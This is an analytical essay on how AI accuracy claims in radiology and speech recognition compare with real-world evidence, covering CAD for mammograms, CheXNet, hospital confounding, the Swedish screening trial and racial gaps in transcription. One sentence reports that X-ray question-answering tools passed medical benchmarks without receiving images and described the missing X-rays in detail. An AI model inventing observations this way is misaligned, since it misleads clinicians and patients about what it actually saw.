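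Seng, Breit and colleagues (2025) report in the summary of *Counting coins in the dark* that AI developments discouraged 396 students, or 33%, from a career in radiology. But the survey question was about which factors students believed made "medical students" avoid the field, so respondents could select AI without being discouraged themselves. Nearly twice as many (62%) selected patient contact. When asked directly about the effect of AI, 60% of students expected it to complement doctors. Only 1.7% of the students at the universities responded, and those with strong opinions about radiology may have been more likely to do so.

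The Canadian survey reported in 2026 suggests that the concern persists. According to a summary by RT Medical, AI discouraged 33% of the students interested in radiology and encouraged 13%. Students who thought AI would reduce demand for radiologists were 50% less likely to be interested in the specialty. RT Medical concludes that the belief alone is enough to change careers. The causation could also run the other way, since students who have already ruled out radiology have little reason to question gloomy forecasts about it.

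To isolate the effect of a headline accuracy figure, a survey would need two similar groups of students, only one of which had seen the figure. By 2024 nearly every student had probably heard about chatbots, and many had read forecasts like Hinton's. Seng and colleagues did not ask how accurate students thought the software was or where they had heard about it. Even if they had, the answers might have been unreliable, because people are often unsure what influenced them. Students also may not follow the career intentions they state in a survey. Employment data record actual choices, but those also depend on pay, the number of training posts and the rules on who may sign a report.

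Surveys about the use of AI don't necessarily measure beliefs about its accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* describes a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association in which more than 81% of physicians said they used AI in their practices, most commonly to summarise research and write clinical notes. Nearly half strongly opposed letting patients use it to interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician. These opponents might think the software is inaccurate, or worry that a frightened patient would misunderstand a correct answer.

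### Researchers' trust in their own benchmarks

Students and physicians mostly hear about benchmark results second-hand. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) surveyed 46 people who work on language technology, 32 of them academic researchers. The survey covered eight tasks, including translation, summarisation and question answering. For each task they knew, participants rated from 1 to 6 how clearly researchers had defined it, how good its benchmarks were, and how much progress there had been.

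Participants who gave a task's benchmarks higher ratings also tended to see more progress on the task. They may reasonably have given more weight to high scores on tests they trusted, or people who like a field may rate everything about it generously. Subramonian and colleagues did not show different participants different scores, so they could not tell these explanations apart. Few of the ratings were below 4, which makes any pattern harder to see.

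Participants rated translation as a fairly well-defined task but had a low opinion of the automatic measures used to score it. Subramonian and colleagues suspect that people outside the field are less likely to make this distinction, and that their impressions of progress may have little to do with how good the benchmarks are.

### Understating what AI can do

Researchers who distrust benchmarks can understate what AI systems can do. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that language researchers often do this, partly in reaction to hype. His main example is Jia and Liang's 2017 experiment, in which misleading sentences fooled programs that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Later papers cited it as evidence about "current" systems, although newer programs were much harder to fool.

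| Program | F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions | F1 with the most damaging misleading sentence | F1 with one misleading sentence picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base, 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base, 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In 2019, the misleading sentences still lowered the scores of the best of these programs by 12 to 20 points, compared with 31 to 42 points in 2017.

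Careful research takes time, so even new papers may describe the weaknesses of old models. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and half examined only BERT, from 2018. Someone who read the latest papers could therefore easily make the mistake of comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one test of what pronouns refer to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa got 96% right.

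Researchers may also build a test from only the questions that a particular model gets wrong, which makes that model certain to fail. A model that answers 99% of questions correctly would score zero on a test made from the other 1%. Such a test can help researchers find weaknesses, but Bowman points out that the score can't show how capable the model is.

Bowman acknowledges that hype is a problem and cites Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation as a clear case. But he worries that exaggerating a system's weaknesses will make warnings about it less effective. A company that can see its software working has little reason to believe critics who call it useless, and it may ignore them when they correctly report that it is biased. Governments and researchers would also be slower to prepare for the effects of more capable systems.

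Evidence about AI now goes out of date even faster. When METR found in early 2025 that AI slowed experienced developers down, sceptics could fairly cite this against the developers' own optimism. METR's next experiment suggested a speed-up, with some uncertainty, so anyone who still cited the slowdown as a fact about AI in general would probably have been wrong. A sceptic who quoted the March 2026 success rate of OpenAI's research agents that October would have understated the current rate by half.

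The debate about radiology has the same weakness. Mousa's explanation of why AI has not replaced radiologists relies partly on evidence about mammography software from the 1990s. That software shows that a product can test well and still disappoint, but it is weak evidence about how well 2026 programs read scans.

People have also taken radiology as reassurance about other jobs. Gans compares the profession to a canary in a coal mine. Because radiologists seemed especially exposed to AI and are still thriving, he is more confident that AI will not displace other workers. But growing demand for scans and payment rules that require a physician's final reading have also helped radiologists keep their jobs, which weakens his argument. Many occupations have neither advantage. Hinton expects AI to replace call-centre workers entirely, because customers will not call much more often when calls cost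 less to answer.

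## Radiology: accuracy in studies and in hospitals

To learn how well software reads scans, researchers have to compare its test scores with what happened after hospitals adopted it. The longest record is for mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen healthy women for cancer, because American clinics have had software to help read them since the late 1990s.

### Computer-aided detection of breast cancer

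Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. In early trials, radiologists with CAD read mammograms more accurately than radiologists without it, according to Mousa. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998. Medicare began paying for it in 2001, adding $7 to the radiologist's fee, and by 2010 clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. (*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* gives slightly different dates, 2002 for the payments and 2008 for the 74%.)

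*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, a 2003 reader study, illustrates why CAD looked promising and how it could increase false alarms. Nineteen radiologists read the mammograms of 120 women, 31 of whom had developed cancer after an apparently normal screening. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2%, but they also wanted to call back healthy women in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%. The software had marked something on the mammograms of 73 of the 89 healthy women.

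About a quarter of the women in this test had cancer, compared with roughly five in 1,000 at an ordinary screening. At the ordinary screening rate, the same changes would mean calling back about 140 more healthy women for each extra cancer found. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the test used only cancers that radiologists had missed, and software has less to add when a tumour is obvious.

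In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a comparison from ordinary clinics. It covered more than 222,000 women at 43 facilities in three states, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Seven of the facilities started using computer-aided detection (CAD) during the study.

| At the seven facilities | Before CAD | With CAD |
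|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

After seven facilities began using computer-aided detection (CAD), biopsies rose by 20%, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. The small rise in sensitivity could be due to chance, since only 156 women with cancer had their mammograms read with CAD. Fenton's team did not assign facilities to use CAD at random, so something else may have changed at those seven at the same time. All seven used the same company's product, which the company later updated.

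A larger study in 2015 made these objections less convincing. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) describes more than 625,000 digital mammograms, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. CAD did not improve any measure of accuracy. Radiologists who used it found more ductal carcinoma in situ, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. In this condition, abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so, so it is hard to say how much the women benefited. In a commentary on the study, adapted in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton called on Medicare to stop covering the software. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018, eleven years after Fenton's own study.

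Computer-aided detection (CAD) did better in some comparisons. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, found that one radiologist with CAD could be an alternative to two radiologists without it. But Mousa cites a review of ten trials of CAD and 17 studies of double reading. In that review, CAD raised the number of women called back by 10% without finding more cancers, whereas adding a second radiologist found more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks.

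The early tests may have misled people partly because radiologists behave differently when there is no patient. Mousa describes a study of 27 mammogram readers that found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a test set and their accuracy in daily work. Automation bias may also have contributed, since specialists in one experiment missed more cancers when CAD failed to mark them.

### CheXNet

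By 2017 researchers had moved on to deep learning, in which a program learns what disease looks like from thousands of labelled images. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) announced a program that could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". Pranav Rajpurkar had also led the team behind the SQuAD reading test, and he used F1 scores in both.

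Four Stanford radiologists, with 4 to 28 years of experience, each labelled the same 420 X-rays. Rajpurkar and colleagues had no independent diagnosis to check the labels against, so they treated each set of labels in turn as the answer key. CheXNet's score was its average F1 against the four radiologists, and each radiologist's score was their average F1 against the other three and CheXNet.

| | F1 |
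|---|---|
| Highest-scoring radiologist | 0.442 |
| CheXNet | 0.435 |
| Average of the four radiologists | 0.387 |
| Lowest-scoring radiologist | 0.356 |

CheXNet beat the radiologists' average by a statistically significant margin, but one of the four radiologists scored higher than CheXNet. All the scores were low. If CheXNet and a radiologist each flagged 100 X-rays, an F1 of 0.435 would mean that only about 44 X-rays were on both lists.

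F1 comes out the same whichever of two readers provides the answer key, so one can work out how well the radiologists agreed with one another:

(4 × 0.387 − 0.435) / 3 ≈ 0.37

CheXNet therefore agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with each other. It could have done this without being better than they were at finding pneumonia. It had learned from reports presumably written by many radiologists, so its answers may have been close to a typical opinion, without individual readers' habits. "Radiologist-level" fairly describes that result, but readers can infer little from it about how many patients with pneumonia CheXNet would have missed.

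Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged that neither CheXNet nor the radiologists had the patient's history or a side view. Up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require the side view. Doctors also diagnose pneumonia partly from symptoms such as fever and cough, and an X-ray can show only signs consistent with the disease.

Critics focused on CheXNet's training labels, which another program had extracted from the written reports on 112,120 X-rays at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner pointed out that many of the images labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat one. A program could score well by detecting drains but miss patients who haven't been treated yet. One example image in the CheXNet paper shows a collapsed lung with a tube in place, although according to the caption the program had detected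 the abnormal lung. The objection weakens CheXNet's results on the diseases in the NIH collection, including collapsed lungs, more than it weakens the comparison with four radiologists, because those radiologists had labelled the 420 images used for it themselves.

The claim spread without these details. *Predicting intubation support requirement of patients using Chest X-ray* (2020) cites CheXNet among programs that detect pneumonia "with radiologist level accuracy". Mousa is sceptical of such results, but she opens her article by stating that CheXNet is more accurate than a panel of certified radiologists. Andrew Ng, one of CheXNet's authors, suggested around that time that even highly specialised doctors could lose work to AI. Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that Ng has since revised his view.

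### X-rays from other hospitals

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether programs like CheXNet would work at hospitals that had not supplied their training data. They used the same type of neural network and 158,323 X-rays from the NIH, the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

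| Source of training X-rays | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at the NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The models did significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues could easily have missed a modest drop in the other two comparisons.

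The score of 0.931 was suspiciously high, because when Zech and colleagues tested the same model on each source separately, it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH ones. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. As a result, more than 90% of the pneumonia cases in the combined collection came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. A model could therefore score well by identifying the hospital, without detecting any signs of pneumonia. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

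Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To check that the pneumonia models were exploiting this, Zech and colleagues selected groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which only the pneumonia rates differed.

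| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the two original hospitals. As the rates moved apart, its score rose on new X-rays from the original hospitals and fell on X-rays from Indiana. A developer who had tested it only at the original hospitals would have chosen the worst model for use elsewhere.

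Building a model for a single hospital may not avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays every time. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

A drop in AUC that looks small can have a large effect in a clinic. Zech and colleagues set a cut-off at which the combined model caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases. At that cut-off, its specificity was 70.6% at the original hospitals but 23.0% in Indiana, where almost 99% of its alarms were false. The Indiana specificity is a rough estimate because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, so the model could miss only one. The hospitals also differed in how readily they labelled an X-ray as pneumonia, which may explain some of the drop.

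Similar failures appeared when researchers rushed to build software for COVID-19. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on a different collection of scans. According to The Medical Republic's *We’re not making this up…*, Stanford researchers found in 2026 that newer tools that answer questions about chest X-rays passed medical benchmarks without receiving any images, and described in detail what the missing X-rays showed.

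External validation can catch many of these faults before a hospital buys the software, but companies often do little of it. Mousa reports that among radiology devices in 2024 whose makers stated the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to exclude blurred images and uncertain diagnoses, which makes the tests easier than routine clinical work. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

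### The Swedish trial and other recent studies

Modern software for mammograms has much better evidence behind it than CAD did. In January 2026, The Lancet published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, in which Gommers and colleagues report the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. For the other half, software first rated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower ratings and two read those with the highest, with the software's marks to help them.

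Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results showed that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers, which surface between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The gain of almost seven percentage points needs some care, because of how such trials calculate sensitivity:

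sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

For every 100 interval cancers (those that surfaced before the next screening) in the group without AI, radiologists had found about 282 cancers at screening. On the same scale, the AI group, which was about the same size, had 88 interval cancers and 363 found at screening. AI therefore helped radiologists find about 29% more cancers at screening, or 81 more on this scale, but there were only 12 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 69 would presumably have appeared later, and finding them early may have spared women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many there were of each kind.

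Even with this uncertainty, the trial is far better evidence than a reader study. It randomly assigned real patients to screening with or without AI, and screening with AI did at least as well as two radiologists, with much less work. The result applies most directly to countries where two people read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads it, so there is no second reading to eliminate. American specialists interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also said that results might vary with more diverse patients and less experienced readers.

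Researchers in Norway have examined a bolder plan, in which radiologists would read only the mammograms that AI classified as high-risk. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a test of the plan on 30,724 past examinations. The software had an AUC of 0.93. The plan would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. These results were calculated from old records, so they can't show how radiologists would behave if nearly every mammogram they saw was suspicious.

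Giving the Norwegian software a woman's earlier mammograms did not significantly change its AUC. This is a little surprising, because radiologists rely on such comparisons. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence Adds Level of Scrutiny to Johns Hopkins Mammogram Reviews* (2026) explains that the hospital's software can't compare images from different years, so it may flag a spot that the radiologist knows has been stable for years. The hospital's radiologists re-examine anything the software flags and consult a colleague if they are still unsure.

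AI can also help choose who needs a better test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, December 2026) reported on a trial of women whose mammograms were clear but whom AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The MRI scans found the cancers, so the trial is evidence for combining AI with MRI, not for AI as a reader of mammograms.

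A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a study of 747,604 women at ten healthcare practices, more than a third of whom paid for an extra AI reading. The women who paid were 21% more likely to have a cancer detected than those who didn't. The difference is weaker evidence for the AI than it seems, because the women chose whether to pay, and those with a family history of breast cancer, for example, may have been more willing to.

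Many radiologists who work with AI are less impressed with it than the best trials might suggest. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70% had a positive view of AI tools, but only 46% said that overall accuracy met their expectations, according to Issue Number One, a site run by a New York journalism school. This is a rare direct measure of calibration error, though it doesn't show how high those expectations were. The survey also covered tools of every kind, most of which have never been tested in anything like the Swedish trial.

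False alarms are part of the reason. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist who co-authored CheXNet, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which findings are real.

### Three misses in 10,000

At a forum held by Crain's New York Business on 25 March 2026, David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that his hospitals' mammogram software was "actually better than human beings". For women not considered high-risk, he said, a negative result was "wrong only about 3 times out of 10,000". At the same forum, Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said that AI could already take the place of many radiologists if hospitals were ready to take on the regulations. Radiology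 Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reported both men's remarks.

Three errors in 10,000 is an accuracy of 99.97%, but only among negative results:

share of negative results that are wrong = missed cancers / (missed cancers + healthy women correctly left alone)

Breast cancer is so uncommon at a single screening that almost any reader scores high on this measure. The base rate determines how good the software has to be. The table assumes a specificity of 90%, about the same as that of radiologists in Fenton's study.

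| Cancers per 10,000 women | Sensitivity needed for negative results to be 99.97% correct | Score of a program that calls every mammogram negative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 73% | 99.90% |
| 30 | 91% | 99.70% |
| 50 | 95% | 99.50% |
| 100 | 97% | 99.00% |

A result of 99.97% is excellent if 50 women in 10,000 have cancer, but a program that never found a cancer would match it if only three did. The rate among women who are not at high risk is probably closer to 50 in 10,000, but Lubarsky did not give the rate for his patients or name a study.

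Fenton's data can also be used to calculate how human readers performed on the same measure. Between 1998 and 2002, these radiologists read about 93% of the mammograms without software.

| Breast tissue | Cancers per 10,000 mammograms | Sensitivity of radiologists | Missed cancers per 10,000 negative results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely fat | 29 | 91.6% | 3 |
| Some dense tissue | 50 | 87.9% | 7 |
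| Mostly dense | 66 | 80.8% | 15 |
| Extremely dense | 57 | 69.0% | 20 |
| All women | 55 | 83.1% | 10 |

Radiologists were therefore right about 99.90% of their negative results overall, and about 99.97% for the women whose mammograms are easiest to read. Dense tissue hides tumours and raises the risk of cancer, so a low-risk group would contain fewer of the mammograms that are hardest to read. Depending on which women Lubarsky meant, his software could have missed a third as many cancers as these radiologists or about the same number. Fenton's team counted cancers diagnosed within one year, and counting over two years would have made the same readings look less accurate.

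Other research makes Lubarsky's figure believable. If radiologists find 50 cancers per 10,000 women, the 2.7% that the Norwegian plan would have missed comes to one or two, not counting cancers the radiologists also missed. In 2025 a team led by Iris Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles, found that the cancers AI missed were few and usually small. They concluded that radiologists could probably trust low-risk results "in the context of an annual screening program", according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). That condition matters because annual screening gives doctors another chance to find a small tumour, and many public hospital patients may not come back every year.

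The figure doesn't support Katz's conclusion, however. He wanted AI to read mammograms first, with radiologists checking only the abnormal ones. The savings would depend on how many women the software flags, which the 99.97% figure doesn't measure. Software that flagged half of all women could reach 99.97% more easily than software that flagged a tenth, but would leave radiologists with five times as many mammograms to read. A result for mammograms also doesn't show how well AI would read the CT scans, MRI scans and ordinary X-rays that make up much of a radiologist's work.

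### The replies

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that hospital administrators were "confidently uninformed" and that reading by AI alone would immediately lead to deaths. Neither he nor Katz could point to a trial that settles whether AI can safely read scans alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, and the Norwegian researchers used only old records. Radiologists miss cancers too, so the useful comparison is between how patients would do with AI alone and how they do now.

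Doctors Council (2026), a union for doctors in the city's public hospitals, said it welcomed technology that strengthened physicians' expertise without replacing it. Other critics questioned the savings. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, said radiologists and their colleagues accounted for less than 1% of its $9.2 billion budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Replacing all of them would save less than $92 million a year, while the system expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Seth makes a similar argument about hospitals in general. He adds that companies disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, so it is unclear who would answer for a missed tumour. Seth works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists and would lose customers if hospitals replaced them.

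Some doctors would not consider any accuracy figure sufficient. In an interview for *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists* (Hall, 2026), Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School compared radiology to flying. He said that aircraft can more or less fly themselves, but that he would still choose one with two pilots, even if he knew the data.

In April, Lubarsky said that headlines about the forum had misrepresented him. At the forum, he had called AI better than people. DistilINFO's *AI Will Not Replace Radiologists, CEO Says* quotes his revised claim that for low-risk patients with "an essentially negative scan", AI is right 99.97% of the time, "as good as a radiologist". In *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, Rad AI welcomed the clarification as an argument for using AI to sort patients, not to replace doctors.

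The new wording also describes a different ratio. In March he was talking about how often a negative result is wrong. Taken literally, the April version gives the software's specificity, which is how often it correctly recognises a negative scan. A specificity of 99.97% would mean only three false alarms per 10,000 healthy women, whereas the radiologists in Fenton's study raised more than 1,000. He almost certainly meant the March ratio, but a hospital executive who took the April wording literally would expect almost no false alarms.

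Lubarsky added that his network was not getting rid of a single radiologist. It has too few to read all the scans patients need, and it turns some patients away to competitors. If software took over the easy mammograms, the network's radiologists could spend the time saved on those patients first.

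## Speech transcription for speakers whom the benchmarks left out

Speech software makes more mistakes with some people's speech than with others'. Microsoft's 2016 claim that its system matched human transcribers on Switchboard calls did not show this difference, although the company's announcement listed accents as an unsolved problem. Since 2020, researchers have measured the difference for Black Americans, people who speak English as a second language, and people who have trouble speaking after a stroke or other brain injury.

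### The 2020 audit

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They cut the interviews into samples of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke, then matched 2,141 samples from Black speakers with 2,141 from white speakers by the speaker's age and sex and the sample's length, for a total of 19.8 hours of speech.

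The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every system showed a large gap. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had error rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest average error rate (41%), followed by Black women (30%), white men (21%) and white women (17%). Even Microsoft's 15% error rate for white speakers was more than twice its research system's error rate on Switchboard, though the recordings and the software were different.

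The gap looks wider when measured by the share of transcripts that are usable. If a transcript with an error rate above 50% is useless, the systems failed on 23% of the samples from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

Speech software of that period usually combined an acoustic model, which estimated the speech sounds in a recording, with a language model, which estimated how likely a sequence of words was. Koenecke and colleagues tried to find out which model caused the gap. Vocabulary could not explain it, because 98% to 99% of the words each group used appeared somewhere in the systems' output. Word order apparently could not explain it either. The companies keep their language models secret, so the researchers used public ones as stand-ins and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in a sentence. GPT-2, an early OpenAI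 model, had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', so the Black speakers' sentences should have been slightly easier to transcribe.

The remaining possible explanation was how the speakers sounded. Koenecke and colleagues found 206 cases in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same sex and about the same age had used the same phrase of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a".

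| Word error rate on identical phrases | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The words were the same, so the difference had to come from how they sounded. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models had probably been trained on too few recordings of Black speakers.

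Grammar may still cause some of the errors. For GPT-2, "he a pastor", a normal sentence in African American English, was much less predictable than "he's a pastor" (a perplexity of 305 compared with 67). Martin and Tang (2020) studied another feature of the dialect, the "be" that marks a repeated action, as in "she be working". *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) cites their work as showing that speech software misinterprets or ignores this "be".

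### Differences in recording quality

The identical phrases rule out differences in wording, but the recordings of Black and white speakers came from separate collections, which different researchers had made with different equipment. If one group's recordings are worse, software will make more mistakes with that group even if it handles both dialects equally well. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) calls this "confounding by provenance".

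Li and colleagues tested Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released publicly in 2022, on a later edition of the same collection of interviews with Black speakers. Whisper's error rate was 56% on taped interviews from Princeville, a small town in North Carolina. It was 29% on 316 remarks by Black residents of Princeville from a professionally recorded documentary, and 25% to 27% on digitally recorded interviews from two sites in Georgia.

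Better equipment probably explains much of that drop, but the film also features different people, who may have spoken more carefully on camera, and an editor may have preferred the clearest remarks. Tape also made little difference in Washington, DC, where Whisper had an error rate of 22.1% on older taped interviews and 19.8% on newer digital ones. Princeville's speech was unusual in its wording as well as its sound. When Li and colleagues trained small language models on data from the other sites, most of the models predicted the Princeville transcripts less accurately than any others.

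Readers can check the 2020 results for the same problem because Koenecke and colleagues reported them by site. The researchers also had a linguist count features of African American English in 50 samples from each of the three sites with Black speakers.

| Site | Speakers | Recording | Median word error rate | Dialect features per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | Cassette, 2004 | 38% | 19 |
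| Washington, DC | 39 Black | Digital, 2016 | 31% | 9 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | Digital, 2016 | 20% | 5 |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | Digital, 2014 | 18% | not counted |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | Digital, 2017 | 15% | not counted |

Excluding Princeville would shrink the gap but not eliminate it. The Washington interviews were digital, and their median error rate was still far above those of the two Californian sites. In Rochester, where speakers used few features of the dialect, the systems did almost as well as in Sacramento. This suggests that the software had trouble with the dialect, which many Black Americans use to some degree and others hardly at all.

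However, digital recordings also vary in quality, and all the white speakers were Californian. A cleaner test would use speakers from one region, recorded on the same equipment. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) used high-quality recordings of 16 long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest reading words in the sentence "write ___ today". They ran the recordings through four commercial systems in 2022.

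| Word error rate | Black | White | Mexican American | Yakama (Native American) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 23% | 21% |

A gap of five percentage points between Black and white speakers remained, compared with 16 points in the 2020 audit. The earlier gap may have been partly due to region and equipment. But people also use fewer features of their dialect when they read from a list, and Scott and colleagues expect that the speakers would have used more of them in conversation. With only four speakers in each group, one person who was hard to understand could have noticeably changed a group's average. IBM's system showed no gap. There is good evidence that a gap existed in these systems, but much weaker evidence of how large it was.

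### Nurses' home visits

*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested speech software on conversations that a health service might want to transcribe. Nurses from VNS Health, a home-care organisation in New York, recorded their visits to older patients. The nurse and patient each wore a small wireless microphone, so the two groups of patients that the study compared used the same equipment.

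| Median word error rate | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's general service | 50% | 33% |
| Amazon's medical service | 54% | 37% |
| Whisper | 75% | 72% |

The gap between the two groups was statistically significant for both Amazon systems but not for Whisper. Whisper had the smallest gap of the three only because it did badly with both groups. A hospital that chose software by the size of the gap would have picked the system that performed worst for both.

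Zolnoori and colleagues recruited the 35 patients mentioned in the abstract, but they calculated error rates from only ten of them, five Black and five white, who produced 860 utterances in total. Utterances from the same patient share a voice, an illness and a room, so the evidence for a racial gap is weaker than 860 utterances would suggest. Alabbad and Alhoshan's summary of the study in *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (2026) gives the median error rates and describes the gap as large enough to matter clinically, but omits the number of patients.

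The high error rates for both groups are more striking than the gap between them. Zolnoori and colleagues picked long recordings with little background noise, and commercial transcription services got about 14% of the words wrong. Eight years after the first parity claim, the best software was well behind paid transcribers on these visits, partly because it also had to work out who was speaking. If it attributed a patient's words to the nurse, they counted as errors even when it had recognised them correctly.

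Error rates were highest for short utterances, and a patient's answer to "Any chest pain?" is usually short. Amazon's general service had an average error rate of 86% for utterances of fewer than five words and 37% for those of more than eleven. It also missed 13 of the 21 medicine names and other medical terms, and the medical service missed 10.

Transcription errors can also distort judgements that other software bases on the transcript. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) used software to rate how well tutors talked with their students. Black tutors were rated higher than white tutors when the software used human transcripts, but this advantage was no longer visible when it used automatic ones. An employer who saw only the final ratings would have had no reason to suspect the transcription.

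### How users respond

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 Black Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Twenty-eight of them changed how they spoke so that the software would understand them, and 23 felt frustrated when it failed. One participant dictated a message that came out with the opposite meaning and wasted a lot of somebody else's time. Most blamed the technology, but five blamed the way they had spoken. The researchers had chosen people who already believed that their speech caused errors, so these numbers don't measure how common such experiences are.

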